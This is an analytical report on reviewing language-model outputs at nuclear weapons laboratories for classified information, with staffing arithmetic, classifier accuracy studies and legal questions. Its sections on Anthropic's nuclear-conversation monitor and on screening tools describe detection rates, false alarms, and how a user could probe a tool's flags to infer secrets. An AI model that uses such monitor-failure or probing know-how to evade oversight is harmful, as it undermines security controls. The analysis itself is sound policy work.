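A month later, the editor of the laboratory's public newspaper wants to report that the workshop has repainted the panels. The editor copies the first sentence from the classified document and changes the tense. The extract needs the two-person declassification review, because a classifier has already marked the document classified. The Classification Officer, or a classifier with written authority for public release, must also review the article. At Los Alamos, a member of the officer's staff might be able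 to take part in both reviews.

Heron's painted panels are not secret, but if no guidance covers the date of the work, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification. The editor can wait for an answer, or leave out the date if the remaining text passes both reviews.

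## How many people would it take to read every output?

The answer about the Heron delivery was only three sentences long, but two classifiers had to review it. If a laboratory wanted a review of everything its model generated, it would need enough classifiers to keep up with all the model's users. A rough estimate takes four numbers:

> reviewers = (answers per day × words per answer) ÷ (words read per minute × reading minutes per day)

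Suppose 5,000 staff members each receive 20 answers a day, and the average answer is 400 words. The model then generates 100,000 answers a day, or 40 million words. A reviewer who reads 200 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 72,000 words. Reading every answer would therefore take about 556 full-time reviewers, or one for every nine staff members.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result is probably too low. It allows no time to consult a classification guide, and it assumes six hours of close reading every day, which few people could sustain.

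### Changing the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one part of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|
| None | 556 |
| Staff receive 5 answers a day | 139 |
| Reviewers also read a 200-word prompt with each answer | 833 |
| Reviewers read 100 words a minute | 1,111 |
| 15,000 people use the model | 1,667 |
| Each answer takes ten minutes, including guide checks and any marking | 2,778 |

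The 15,000 users match the planned access to Venado that the Albuquerque Journal reported in early 2025.

The number of people needed depends most on the ten minutes assumed for each review. Reading takes only two of those minutes, so hiring faster readers would hardly help. A note about a meeting would take less than ten minutes to review, but a paragraph that involves three classification guides could easily take more.

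The table's figures are also for full-time reviewers, but classifiers at Los Alamos mostly have their own research to do. If each read for one hour a day, the original example would need 3,333 classifiers, two-thirds the number of people who use the model. Their appointments would also have to cover the right mix of subjects.

### How much do laboratory staff use language models?

None of the weapons laboratories appears to have published how many answers its staff receive each day. Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, studied the use of an internal chatbot from January to August 2024 at Argonne National Laboratory, a research laboratory in Illinois that employs several thousand people. Use was small but growing, and few of the 66 employees they surveyed had made language models a regular part of their work.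 The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these figures are a poor guide to use in 2026.

Sandia's chatbot for unclassified work opened in May 2024. By February 2025 more than 10,000 people, nearly every employee or contractor with their own computer, had used it at least once, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. An assumption of 5,000 users is therefore modest for a large laboratory, but the Sandia count doesn't distinguish people who tried the chatbot once from people who use it all day.

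Cost is unlikely to limit use much. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Livermore's computing center let staff use a model it hosted at no charge, including on its classified machines. Staff could use commercial models only with unclassified information, and each user had an allowance of $500 a year for them. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (the text fragments that models generate), $500 would buy about 37 million words of output, which would take one reviewer about two years to read.

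### Text that no user reads

In the original example, each user receives 8,000 words a day, which takes 40 minutes to read. Reading time limits how many answers people ask for, but it doesn't limit software that sends prompts to a model. An agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps, may generate text at every step, and its user may look only at the final result.

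A model that generates 40 words a second takes half an hour to produce as much text as a reviewer can read in a day. If each of the 5,000 staff ran an agent that generated 200,000 words a day, the laboratory would need about 13,900 reviewers, or nearly three per user.

Language models at Argonne National Laboratory have already produced output on this scale. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets researchers run the models on the laboratory's own computers. In about ten months from July 2024, 76 users sent it 8.7 million requests, and the models generated more than 10 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 7.5 billion words. Reading them over the same ten months would have taken about 500 full-time reviewers, or six to seven per user.

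More than half of the text came from 49 batch requests, in which a user submits a file of prompts for the model to work through. Each batch generated about 95 million words on average, which would take one person more than five years to read. The other 4.1 million were single requests, averaging more than 250 per user per working day, so scripts must have sent most of them.

Argonne's users may not be typical. Tanikanti and colleagues give writing descriptions of genomic features as one example of batch work, and a few heavy users could account for most of the total. But weapons scientists also have large datasets to describe and could use a model in the same way.

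### How many classifiers and decisions are there now?

The Department of Energy does not appear to publish a count of its derivative classifiers. An older version of its classification order required a "sufficient number and distribution" of them at each headquarters and field office, which left each office to judge what was sufficient.

The history of the Los Alamos Classification Office suggests that a laboratory could not add hundreds of classifiers quickly. In 2017 Department of Energy evaluators found that the office had too few analysts and support staff to train and keep track of the laboratory's classifiers. The problem was still unresolved in 2019, when a survey described the office as overworked and understaffed, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. Los Alamos reclassified the analysts' jobs as technical posts in July 2021, which attracted more experienced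 scientists and engineers, and evaluators judged the staffing adequate that August. The shortage took about four years to fix, even though it was only in the office that supports the classifiers.

Government-wide figures exist for the number of derivative classification decisions, but not for the number of people who make them. Agencies used to report their decision counts each year to the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives.

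| Fiscal year | Reported decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 77,515,636 | Price (2015) |
| 2015 | 52,778,354 | National Coalition for History |
| 2016 | 55,206,368 | Price (2017) |

The figures come from Price (2015), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* (National Coalition for History), and Price (2017), in *National Archives*. They are estimates and far less exact than they look, and the State Department's inspector general had found flaws in that department's count, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016) explains.

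With 250 working days a year, the laboratory in the example would generate 25 million answers, almost half the number of classification decisions the government reported for 2016. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because agencies reported only decisions to classify something as Top Secret, Secret or Confidential and left out reviews that found a document unclassified. They counted emails but not copies. The annual reports are also a poor guide to work on Restricted Data (RD), because they cover the executive order's system for National Security Information.

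The Department of Energy's intelligence office reported a smaller count of 5,737 derivative decisions, apparently for fiscal year 2012, and 90% of them concerned emails, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2014). The example laboratory would generate that many answers in less than half an hour of an eight-hour day. The intelligence office had trouble checking even this smaller number of decisions. Its annual accuracy check in 2012 covered about 140 finished intelligence products and none of the emails.

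The department's handling of email suggests how it copes when there is more text than its reviewers can read. The inspector general wanted staff to mark classified emails properly on screen, but managers objected that many email users were not derivative classifiers. One solution they suggested was to let every user become a classifier for National Security Information. By 2016 some sites were still objecting to the cost of marking each paragraph of an email, even though the writers had to do the marking themselves.

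### How accurate are human reviewers?

In 2014, the inspectors examined 231 documents and emails from three parts of the department and reported that 65% had marking errors. Most were paperwork errors, such as a wrong declassification date or missing portion markings. The percentage may be too high because it is 151 errors divided by 231 items, and the inspectors noted that one item could have several errors.

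Only five items, about 2%, had the wrong classification. One email was marked classified but contained nothing classified. Three were marked unclassified but had classified attachments. The fifth, a document marked as National Security Information, also contained Formerly Restricted Data, so it could have been automatically declassified by mistake.

The inspectors returned two years later, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017) covers 232 documents and emails. None had a critical error, such as a classification that was too low. Seventeen had major errors, including classifications that were too high, and 153 had only marking errors. The department had introduced a new scale for rating errors by then, so we can't tell from the two sets of results whether classifiers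 had improved.

These results are fairly reassuring about the decision that matters most, but both inspections left out RD, which makes up most of the department's classified information. The inspectors also chose their samples by judgment, not at random. Even if the 232 items had been a random sample, finding no critical errors would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, or 1,300 critical errors a day among 100,000 daily answers.

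Many of the 2017 marking errors at one site came from a template based on an incorrect example in a departmental marking guide. Mistakes of this kind repeat, so if reviewers misread a guide topic and a model often generates sentences on that topic, they could clear the same secret hundreds of times in slightly different words.

### Restricted Data in released records

Better evidence on RD comes from files the government had already opened to the public. A 1998 law requires the Secretary of Energy to tell Congress about RD and Formerly Restricted Data that agencies released by accident when they declassified records. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) says the Department of Energy began its search through the National Archives in 1999. The table gives results from the department's 3rd, 15th, 19th, 20th, 21st and 25th reports, and from the 22nd, which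 Aftergood summarizes.

| Report | Date | Pages examined | Pages with RD or Formerly RD | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Between 1999 and 2004 | About 100 million | 840 | 1 in 119,000 |
| 15th | October 2004 | About 1.36 million | 584 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 19th | January 2006 | 150,960 | 115 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 20th | February 2006 | 299,860 | 47 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 21st | Between February and August 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |
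| 22nd | August 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| 25th | Between August 2006 and September 2008 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

The highest rate is more than 400 times the lowest. Most of the difference probably comes from which records the department searched, since the nine pages in the 21st report came from microfilm and other batches from different collections. Much of the material was not about weapon design. Only 16 of the 115 pages in the 19th report contained RD (Aftergood, 2006, *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info*). The most common type of disclosure was the location of old weapons storage depots.

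A reviewer's miss rate is the share of classified pages that the reviewer fails to notice. The reports do not give the number of classified pages in the files before the first review, so the miss rate cannot be calculated from the discovery that about one released page in a few thousand was classified. Suppose a million released pages still contain 400 classified ones. The first reviewers missed 1% of the classified pages if there were 40,000 to begin with, but all of them if there were only 400. The department's own searchers may also have missed some pages, so the true numbers may be higher.

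Some of the records in the 25th report belonged to the State Department, whose first reviewers were looking mainly for diplomatic secrets. A derivative classifier appointed for nuclear weapons should do better on weapons text. But old diplomatic files contain little RD, while engineers would ask a model trained on the Heron archive mostly about Heron. The model's outputs would therefore contain more classified sentences, and more of them could get past its reviewers, even if those reviewers were much more careful.

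### Rare secrets and tired reviewers

Suppose reviewers miss 1% of the classified answers they read and wrongly mark 2% of the unclassified ones as classified. Both rates are illustrative, though the 2% is close to the share of misclassified items in the 2014 inspection.

If one answer in ten is classified, the example laboratory generates 10,000 classified answers a day, and reviewers miss 100 of them. If only one in a thousand is classified, they miss one a day and catch 99, but they also mark about 2,000 unclassified answers as classified. About 95% of the answers they mark therefore contain nothing classified, and each would need a second reviewer before anyone could declassify it.

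The work would also be dull. At 180 answers a day, each reviewer would see a classified one only about once a week. People who search for something rare tend to become less careful, a familiar problem in airport baggage screening. The miss rate would therefore probably rise above 1%. A classifier who reads two memos a week, written by colleagues who flag the doubtful passages, has a much easier task.

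The inspector general's 2017 report attributed errors partly to a lack of attention to detail and partly to classifiers who rarely classified anything. Full-time reviewers would get plenty of practice, which should help, but the monotony would probably make them less attentive. The inspector general's reports did not test fatigue. A laboratory could measure its effect by adding answers of known classification to the queue and counting how many its reviewers marked correctly.

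### Counting only what people keep or send

In practice, no laboratory would need to review every answer. Many are trivial, and most answers probably disappear when the user closes the window, before release, permanent filing or the 180-day limit on working papers makes a final review necessary. Some answers have nothing to do with classified subjects. For example, use of Sandia's chatbot spiked the day before employees' performance forms were due.

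The next table repeats the estimate for different shares of the 100,000 daily answers.

| Share needing final review | Answers per day | Reviewers, reading only | Reviewers, ten minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 556 | 2,778 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 111 | 556 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 28 | 139 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6 | 28 |

At 1% or 5%, review starts to look feasible for a large laboratory, although 139 extra full-time classifiers would still be a lot. At 20%, the time spent on guides and markings cancels out the saving, and the laboratory again needs 556 people.

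The right share depends partly on how the software stores conversations. Argonne's chatbot did not save prompts or answers in 2024, though users could copy or download them. If a laboratory's software saved every conversation on a classified system for a year, every answer would be kept past the 180-day limit and the share would be 100%.

The answers that people keep are also probably longer and more technical than average, and so slower to review. An engineer who combines a dozen answers into one report needs only one review. But under the notice from UCOR, adding information to a reviewed document creates a new document that needs another review. An engineer who keeps asking the model to improve a finished report could therefore send the same pages back to the classifier several times.

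The share of text that people keep or send is likely to be much higher for automated work, because people usually run a large batch to keep the results. Even if Argonne's 76 users had kept or sent only 1% of their text, reading that 1% would have taken about five full-time reviewers.

Los Alamos has a similar project on its classified network. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that by January 2026 could search more than two million documents, many of them from the laboratory's weapons archive. Its manager estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents, so the team had language models summarize them and extract keywords. The laboratory has good reason to keep those summaries for as long as it uses Terrier. If each of the two million documents has a summary, and the summaries average 100 words, one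 reviewer would need about 11 years to read them all, not counting time spent consulting classification guides.

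## Can software do the classifying?

A program could process Terrier's two million summaries much faster than a person could. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), Dobrovolskyi tested a model that took about 4.4 seconds per document. At that speed, one computer would take about 102 days to process the summaries, and a hundred computers would take about one day.

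Speed helps only if the program is accurate enough and the rules let a laboratory act on its results. Several published tests have measured accuracy, but none used Restricted Data (RD) or a Department of Energy classification guide.

### Tests on declassified and leaked documents

Researchers without clearances can't train a program on current secrets, so most use government documents that are now public. Schneier's *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets* reproduces the abstract of a study in which Souza, Coelho and colleagues applied machine learning to nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They looked for features that made a cable more likely to be classified, such as international negotiations and military operations. These features describe a cable's subject, which often isn't enough to determine its classification. In the Heron example, the existence of painted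 panels is unclassified, but their number is Secret Restricted Data.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained several programs to predict the original classification level of declassified documents. The best was DeBERTa, a small language model that labels text instead of generating it. It correctly identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Its macro F1 score, which penalizes both missed documents and wrong labels and weights each level equally, was 0.75 out of 1. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain.

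Their data came from a collection that Bass, Albanese and Zampieri describe in *DISC*. It has 2,450 documents on US policy towards Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, of which only 146 are Top Secret. A program that found 70% of those would miss about 44. Of the 146, 132 concern China, so a program could do fairly well by learning to associate China with Top Secret.

Bass and colleagues give an example of an uncertain label. Their program marked a sentence about Taiwan's air defenses as classified, but the archive listed it as unclassified. After an internet search turned up a leak on the same subject, reported in 2023, they concluded that the human label was wrong. They may be right, but the leak is weak evidence of how officials should have classified a document written decades earlier, and a derivative classifier would need a guide topic to overrule the label.

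The text may also be unreliable. Bass and colleagues used a language model to correct scanning errors in old paper documents. One of their examples, captioned as error-free, appears to contain a serious mistake in a passage about replacing weapons that Israel had sold to Iran. Although the scan is garbled, the replacements were clearly meant for Israel, but in the corrected version the United States sells them to Iran. Changing one word in a weapons report could easily change the classification.

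Bass and colleagues also express the problem of association as an inequality:

> level of a document ≥ highest level of any paragraph in it

The two sides are equal for many documents, but an association or a compilation can make the left side higher. A program that judges each paragraph separately may therefore mark the document too low. Similarly, a program that judges each sentence separately may mark the Marlin Gray paragraph too low.

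### Programs that read the markings

In tests by Bass and colleagues, a program called BERT separated classified from unclassified text with an F1 score of 0.98. They don't describe removing the original markings, so the program may have relied partly on words such as "SECRET".

Such markings can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a simple program based on word counts to classify diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The program was right 99.0% of the time on the raw cables. After they deleted leftover markings, such as the "(C)" that opens a Confidential paragraph, its accuracy fell to 86.26% on a test of 16,000 cleaned cables.

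The lower figure is a better guide to generated text, which has no reliable markings. BERT did best on the cleaned cables, with an accuracy of 89.14%, but it missed about 13% of the sensitive ones. The researchers counted a cable as sensitive if its label was "Limited Official Use", a handling restriction that isn't a classification level, so the program wasn't learning to separate classified cables from unclassified ones.

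BERT processed only the first 256 tokens of each cable, or about 190 words, so it left out the end of most sensitive cables, which have a median length of 276 words. The same group tried to fix this in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Their system processes the beginning and end of each cable and combines the results from two programs. If a separate check of the whole document gives a different result, a small language model makes the final decision. The full system found 93.54% of the sensitive cables and missed about one in fifteen.

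A program can also label individual sentences. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used a language model to find passages that reveal internal deliberations, which US agencies may withhold from the public. The model was small enough to run on consumer hardware, so nobody had to send unreviewed documents to an outside company. It missed fewer sensitive sentences than earlier programs when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included examples based on past errors. A weapons laboratory could use the same method, with examples based on its own misclassified sentences, but deliberations are a much easier subject for a general model than weapon design.

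### The 95% result

Dobrovolskyi reports that the model was 95.0% accurate in sorting 1,000 artificial documents into seven categories: passwords and other credentials, personal data, financial records, medical records, malicious code or messages, confidential material, and safe documents. Nearly 60% of the model's training examples came from another language model, GPT-4, and Dobrovolskyi created both the training set and the test.

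Only 100 of the test documents were confidential, a category that mixes military orders and intelligence with companies' internal papers. The model correctly labeled all 100 and wrongly labeled ten others confidential. In a second test, it was 93.8% accurate on 500 documents from public collections, but none of those documents were confidential.

The model was much worse at finer distinctions, choosing the right one of 51 subcategories only 48.2% of the time. That is a bad sign for derivative classification, where a classifier has to find the topic that applies among the thousands in the Department of Energy's guides.

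Two people independently relabelled 200 of the documents. The model had disagreed with the original label on 25 of these, and the reviewers decided that the label was wrong in 15 cases. After they corrected the labels and removed five ambiguous documents, the model's accuracy on this sample was 90.8%. If the people who label the test data make about as many mistakes as the model, a laboratory can't tell how accurate the model is without rechecking the labels.

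Dobrovolskyi also tried 48 fixed text patterns, a method many commercial screening tools use, and found none of the confidential documents. Similarly, a search for "fourteen" would miss a sentence about two racks of seven Heron panels.

BERT dates from 2018, and the best language models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the programs in these studies. A laboratory could probably build a more accurate tool, but it would still need reliable labels to prove that the tool was more accurate.

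### The nuclear classifier for Claude

Anthropic worked with NNSA and the national laboratories on a program that monitors Claude users' conversations about nuclear technology. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons development from harmless discussion of energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, here meaning software that assigns labels.

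The partners could not test the program on classified material or share users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts and NNSA checked their labels. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The program detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

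These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. When Anthropic used the program on real conversations, it raised false alarms, some of them for conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A later step that summarized several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The program also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running.

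This is the only one of the tests that dealt specifically with nuclear weapons, but the program checks for signs that a user might be trying to build a weapon, while a derivative classifier decides whether information is classified. An engineer's routine question about repainting the Heron panels would show no such signs, although the answer could be Secret Restricted Data, and a stranger who asks how to build a bomb may receive an answer that contains only unclassified physics.

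### Government tools

A Defense Department project, "Modernizing Declassification with Digital Transformation," has tested software on the related task of declassification. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security did the work. The head of the department's declassification office told Federal News Network that the project had validated a proof of concept. Declassification software mostly deals with old records, whose sensitivity may have faded, while a model's answers can concern current work.

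In 2025 the Air Force was still building a tool called Battering Ram to digitize its classification guides, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. The Department of Energy reported in its 2022 review of classification guidance that it already wrote its guides in a structured format that software can read, with links between topics on similar information. In the same review, the department said it did not use an electronic tool to mark documents in accordance with its guides, and it does not appear to have announced one since.

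The department has a good test for classification software in the exams it gives candidates for derivative classifier at headquarters. Candidates take an exam for each subject area. They receive sentences, paragraphs or multiple-choice questions and must give the level, category and any handling restrictions, and cite the guide topic that applies. In 2022 the Office of Classification maintained 57 of these exams and had graded 2,679 attempts in five years. It counted 534 certified derivative classifiers, apparently at headquarters alone.

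A laboratory could give a program the same exams, which are much closer to an RD decision than any of the published tests. A good score would not be enough, because an exam probably contains far more classified sentences than a day of ordinary answers. The laboratory would also have to test whether the program detects associations across a long conversation and refers a question when no topic applies.

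### The arithmetic of rare secrets

Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 answers with provisional markings, and 2% of them contain information above their marking. It checks them with a tool that performs about as well as the best published results. The tool flags 95% of the answers that are marked too low (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the others (its specificity).

The tool flags 1,900 of the 2,000 problem answers and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the other 98,000, which makes 4,900 false alarms. Of its 6,800 flags, only 1,900, or about 28%, are right. The general formula is:

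> share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of answers that contain information above their marking. When *p* is small, false alarms from the much larger group of harmless answers outnumber the correct detections. The table gives the result under other assumptions, and its last row uses BERT's error rates on the cleaned cables.

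| Change to the example | Missed | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4,900 | 6,800 | 28% |
| *p* is 10% | 500 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 68% |
| *p* is 0.1% | 5 | 4,995 | 5,090 | 2% |
| Specificity is 99% | 100 | 980 | 2,880 | 66% |
| Sensitivity is 99%, specificity is 80% | 20 | 19,600 | 21,580 | 9% |
| BERT's rates, from Zainab and colleagues | 267 | 7,900 | 9,600 | 18% |

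In the original test, about 92% of BERT's "sensitive" labels were right, because more than half of the cables were sensitive. With the same error rates, only 18% of those labels would be right if one answer in fifty were sensitive. Precision measured on a balanced set of documents is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in daily use.

Most tools calculate a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more secrets but also produces more false alarms, as in the fifth row. If each reviewer works six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each flag, checking the original 6,800 flags in a day would take about 189 reviewers. The lower threshold would require about 600.

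Even 600 people is far fewer than the 2,778 needed to review every answer at that pace. About one in 930 of the 93,200 answers that the tool doesn't flag would contain information above its marking, compared with one in 50 of all answers. But the laboratory would still miss 100 problem answers a day, or 25,000 in a working year, plus any that its reviewers overlooked among the flagged answers.

Those misses would probably be systematic. If the tool fails to multiply two racks by seven panels, it will fail every time the model generates that sentence. Adding a second tool would help most if it made different mistakes. If their errors were independent, the two tools together would miss only five of the 2,000 problem answers, but they would raise nearly twice as many false alarms. Tools trained on the same labelled documents are likely to share many errors, so the improvement would probably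 be smaller.

### The legal standing of software

The first obstacle for a laboratory that wanted software to make the final decision would be the definition of a derivative classifier. The eCFR text of Part 1045 defines the classifier as a "person specifically trained" and, when required, designated to classify in areas where they have expertise. "Person" covers corporations, government agencies and any "other entity", so a lawyer might try to argue that it includes a program.

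That argument is weak because everything else on the list is a human being or an organization that can have legal duties, and a program is neither. The Department of Energy's Order 475.2B is clearer, since it allows only "individuals with appropriate authorities" to classify information, documents or material. Human classifiers can't delegate this authority, so they can't pass the job to a program. Part 1045 also relies on penalties such as suspension, dismissal and prosecution, which can't be imposed on software.

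Software can do many of the tasks that come before and after a classification decision. Under section 1045.140(d), a derivative classifier "applies or authorizes the application of" the markings on an RD document, so a program may stamp the pages and fill in the authority block once a classifier has made the decision. A program may also highlight a doubtful sentence, suggest a guide topic, or put precautionary markings on working papers, since those markings don't require a classifier.

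The legal problem arises when nobody reviews the answers the tool does not flag. If an unflagged answer remains a working paper, no one has decided its classification. If the laboratory releases it as a final unclassified document without a classifier's review, the software has in effect made the decision.

### Could a screening tool use the consistent-output exception?

The consistent-output exception already allows one human decision to cover thousands of pages that no classifier reads. Suppose the laboratory installs a screening tool between the Heron model and the printer. The tool holds back every answer it flags and lets the rest through as unclassified. The laboratory could argue that the model and the tool together form one program whose printed output is always unclassified.

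With the error rates in the example, the claim would be false for about one in every 930 printed answers, so an officer could not honestly call the output consistent. The order doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so it is unclear whether one mistake in a million would satisfy it, though a strict officer would probably say it would not.

The officer who cleared the twelve Drybrush fields could match each one to a guide topic. For free text, even with a more accurate tool, the officer would have to rely on an error rate from past answers. That rate could rise as soon as engineers asked about a new subject or the laboratory retrained the model.

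The exception fits the tool's own report much better. If the report contains only an answer's number, a score and the word "flag" or "clear", a Classification Officer could review those fields once. That determination would cover the report but not the text of the answers.

The laboratory could instead seek an equivalency, the regulation's term for an approved alternative procedure. Under Order 475.2B's own process, a field office manager must identify the requirement, explain the need and describe the alternative measures. For the weapons laboratories, NNSA's Classification Officer decides in consultation with the director of the Office of Classification.

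Part 1045 allows equivalencies only for its "procedural provisions". An equivalency could arguably cover a plan in which software screens answers and people check a sample of those it clears. Giving software the classifier's authority would change who makes the decision, so the department would more likely have to amend the regulation.

### Why the tool may be classified

To recognize the number of Heron panels, a tool needs the information that the number is classified, and perhaps the number itself. The guides list what is classified, and some guides are themselves classified. Part 1045 restricts even an unclassified guide to people with a need to know, along with any other matter that contains the guide's topics. That would include a tool with a searchable copy of the guide.

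Whether trained weights are classified is less certain. They would be classified matter, like the weights of the Heron model, if someone could extract RD from them. A laboratory would probably protect the weights at the same level as the training documents until a classifier decided.

A user might also learn secrets from the tool's decisions. Suppose an engineer who isn't allowed to know how many panels Heron has submits three sentences, claiming that it has twelve, thirteen and fourteen. A tool trained on the real reports might flag only the last. A tool that applied the guide topic literally would flag all three and reveal much less. The laboratory could also limit how many variations a user may submit, but a patient user might still find a pattern.

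The Department of Energy explained in its 2022 review that need-to-know restrictions prevent it from merging its guides across all subjects. A single tool trained on all 128 guides would combine the information those restrictions keep apart, so few people could have full access to it. Separate tools for subjects such as paint and security would avoid this problem, but they could miss an association between a delivery date and a guard's hours.

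Gelbard and Hamilton suggest having a tool look up the relevant guidance for each document instead of relying only on its training. The tool could then search only the guides that a particular user is allowed to see, and the laboratory could replace a guide without retraining the tool.

A classified tool can't run on an unclassified network, where a leak would do the most damage. In the Anthropic project, NNSA avoided this problem by writing its list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company, so Anthropic could use the resulting program on ordinary conversations. A laboratory could build a similar tool from unclassified descriptions of sensitive subjects. The tool might flag any mention of Heron's panels together with a quantity, but it couldn't recognize a secret whose description is classified.

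### The cost of checking

If a human classifier has to check every result, the tool may save no time. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes this argument about export controls. US officials assign each controlled item to a numbered category on a public list, and the category helps determine whether an exporter needs a license. The paper argues that no errors are acceptable and that checking a category takes as much effort as choosing it. A model would therefore save labor only if it were at least as reliable as a human licensing officer, so that nobody had to check its work.

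A model could match human officers without being error-free, because officers make mistakes. Department of Energy inspectors found that the department's human classifiers sometimes mark documents wrongly, and the department still relies on them. A better standard for a screening tool would compare its errors, and the harm they cause, with those of the people who would otherwise do the work.

The claim about effort is strongest when the tool finds nothing. To confirm that a paragraph is unclassified, a classifier must still read all of it, look for associations and consider what an expert could infer. The tool's answer might make the review worse if the classifier reads less carefully after seeing the word "clear".

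Confirming a specific finding can be much quicker. If the tool highlights "two racks of seven" and cites the topic on the number of panels, the classifier can multiply, open the guide and agree within a minute. The rest of the document still needs a review before it gets a final marking, because it could contain something more sensitive. But one confirmed secret is enough to keep an answer on the classified system. If highlighting cut the average check from ten minutes to three, about 57 reviewers could handle the 6,800 flags, instead of 189.

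The IAPS evidence on accuracy is thin. IAPS gave a few example questions to one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the regulations. The model combined rules from different sections, converted units correctly and identified a computer board from a photograph. It also picked up hints, such as a description that listed exactly the measurements needed to apply a rule. IAPS recommends a pilot with realistic documents and difficult cases, since officials already know the categories of common items. The same reasoning applies to weapons work, where a tool would probably do best on the routine sentences that classifiers find easy.

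A laboratory would also have to check the tool. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand classified answers, the laboratory would need about 3,000 classified test answers and no misses. Classifiers would have to label each answer, preferably with two people working independently. The laboratory would then need to sample the answers that the tool did not flag. If one in 930 of those were a miss, reviewers would have to read about 9,300 to find ten misses. That would take one person about 52 working days for the reading alone, or about 260 days at ten minutes per answer.

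## Which arrangements would reduce the number of outputs needing review?

People still have to check the outputs that screening software flags. A laboratory could reduce the review work further by changing when it reviews text, what form the model's answers take, or which documents and subjects those answers cover. This section starts from the earlier example, in which a model generates 100,000 answers a day and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 2,778 full-time reviewers.

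### Review at export

Under the simplest arrangement, software marks every answer system-high as soon as the model generates it. A derivative classifier reads the answer only if someone wants to keep it, publish it, or send it to people who had no part in developing it. The order's rule on printed output and Part 1045's rule on working papers support this arrangement. If users keep or send 5% of answers, the laboratory needs about 139 reviewers.

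The laboratory would have to delete unreviewed conversations before the 180-day limit for working papers. Deletion is harder for text the laboratory wants to keep, such as Terrier's document summaries. Software could regenerate each summary every five months so that none reached the limit, but an inspector might well consider that an evasion.

The main objection to this arrangement is overclassification. Most answers marked Secret Restricted Data (RD) would contain nothing secret, yet colleagues without the right clearance could not read them. Critics say the government already keeps far too much secret. Columbia Magazine reports that some 400 million pages of old classified material were still in storage when George W. Bush left office. Steven Aftergood, a transparency advocate, told the magazine that "very few" of them could have met the standard for staying secret that long. Part 1045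 also forbids officials to "unduly restrict dissemination by assigning an improper classification level" to information.

The reply is that laboratories already handle drafts on classified systems this way. The pages in Aftergood's criticism had been classified for decades, whereas most generated answers would carry only a precautionary marking and disappear within months. This answers the legal objection fairly well, but an engineer who wants to show a harmless paragraph to a supplier still has to wait for a derivative classifier to review it, and many engineers will decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

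A blanket marking also doesn't show which facts are classified. Suppose an engineer on the Heron project reads a system-high answer that mentions nine days of drying and fourteen panels. A week later, the engineer writes an email on an unclassified computer and has to remember which of the two facts is classified. The export review doesn't cover that email because no file left the classified system.

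System-high marking also doesn't enforce need to know. Everyone on the system may have the right clearance, but a paint engineer doesn't need to read about the guard at the north shed.

### Fixed forms

A laboratory could use the consistent-output exception if it stopped the model from writing prose. Suppose the Heron model reads inspection reports and fills in a form with ten fields, choosing each entry from a short list, such as "smooth", "rough" or "cracked" for a panel's surface. Software rejects any other entry. The Classification Officer reviews the form once and documents its classification, and engineers can then print completed forms without further review.

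If all ten fields are yes-or-no questions, the form can be filled in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. A reviewer who spent a minute on each could read them all in about three days. With five choices per field there are nearly 10 million ways, so the reviewer would have to check the fields and their combinations rather than every completed form. Ten fields make a manageable 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

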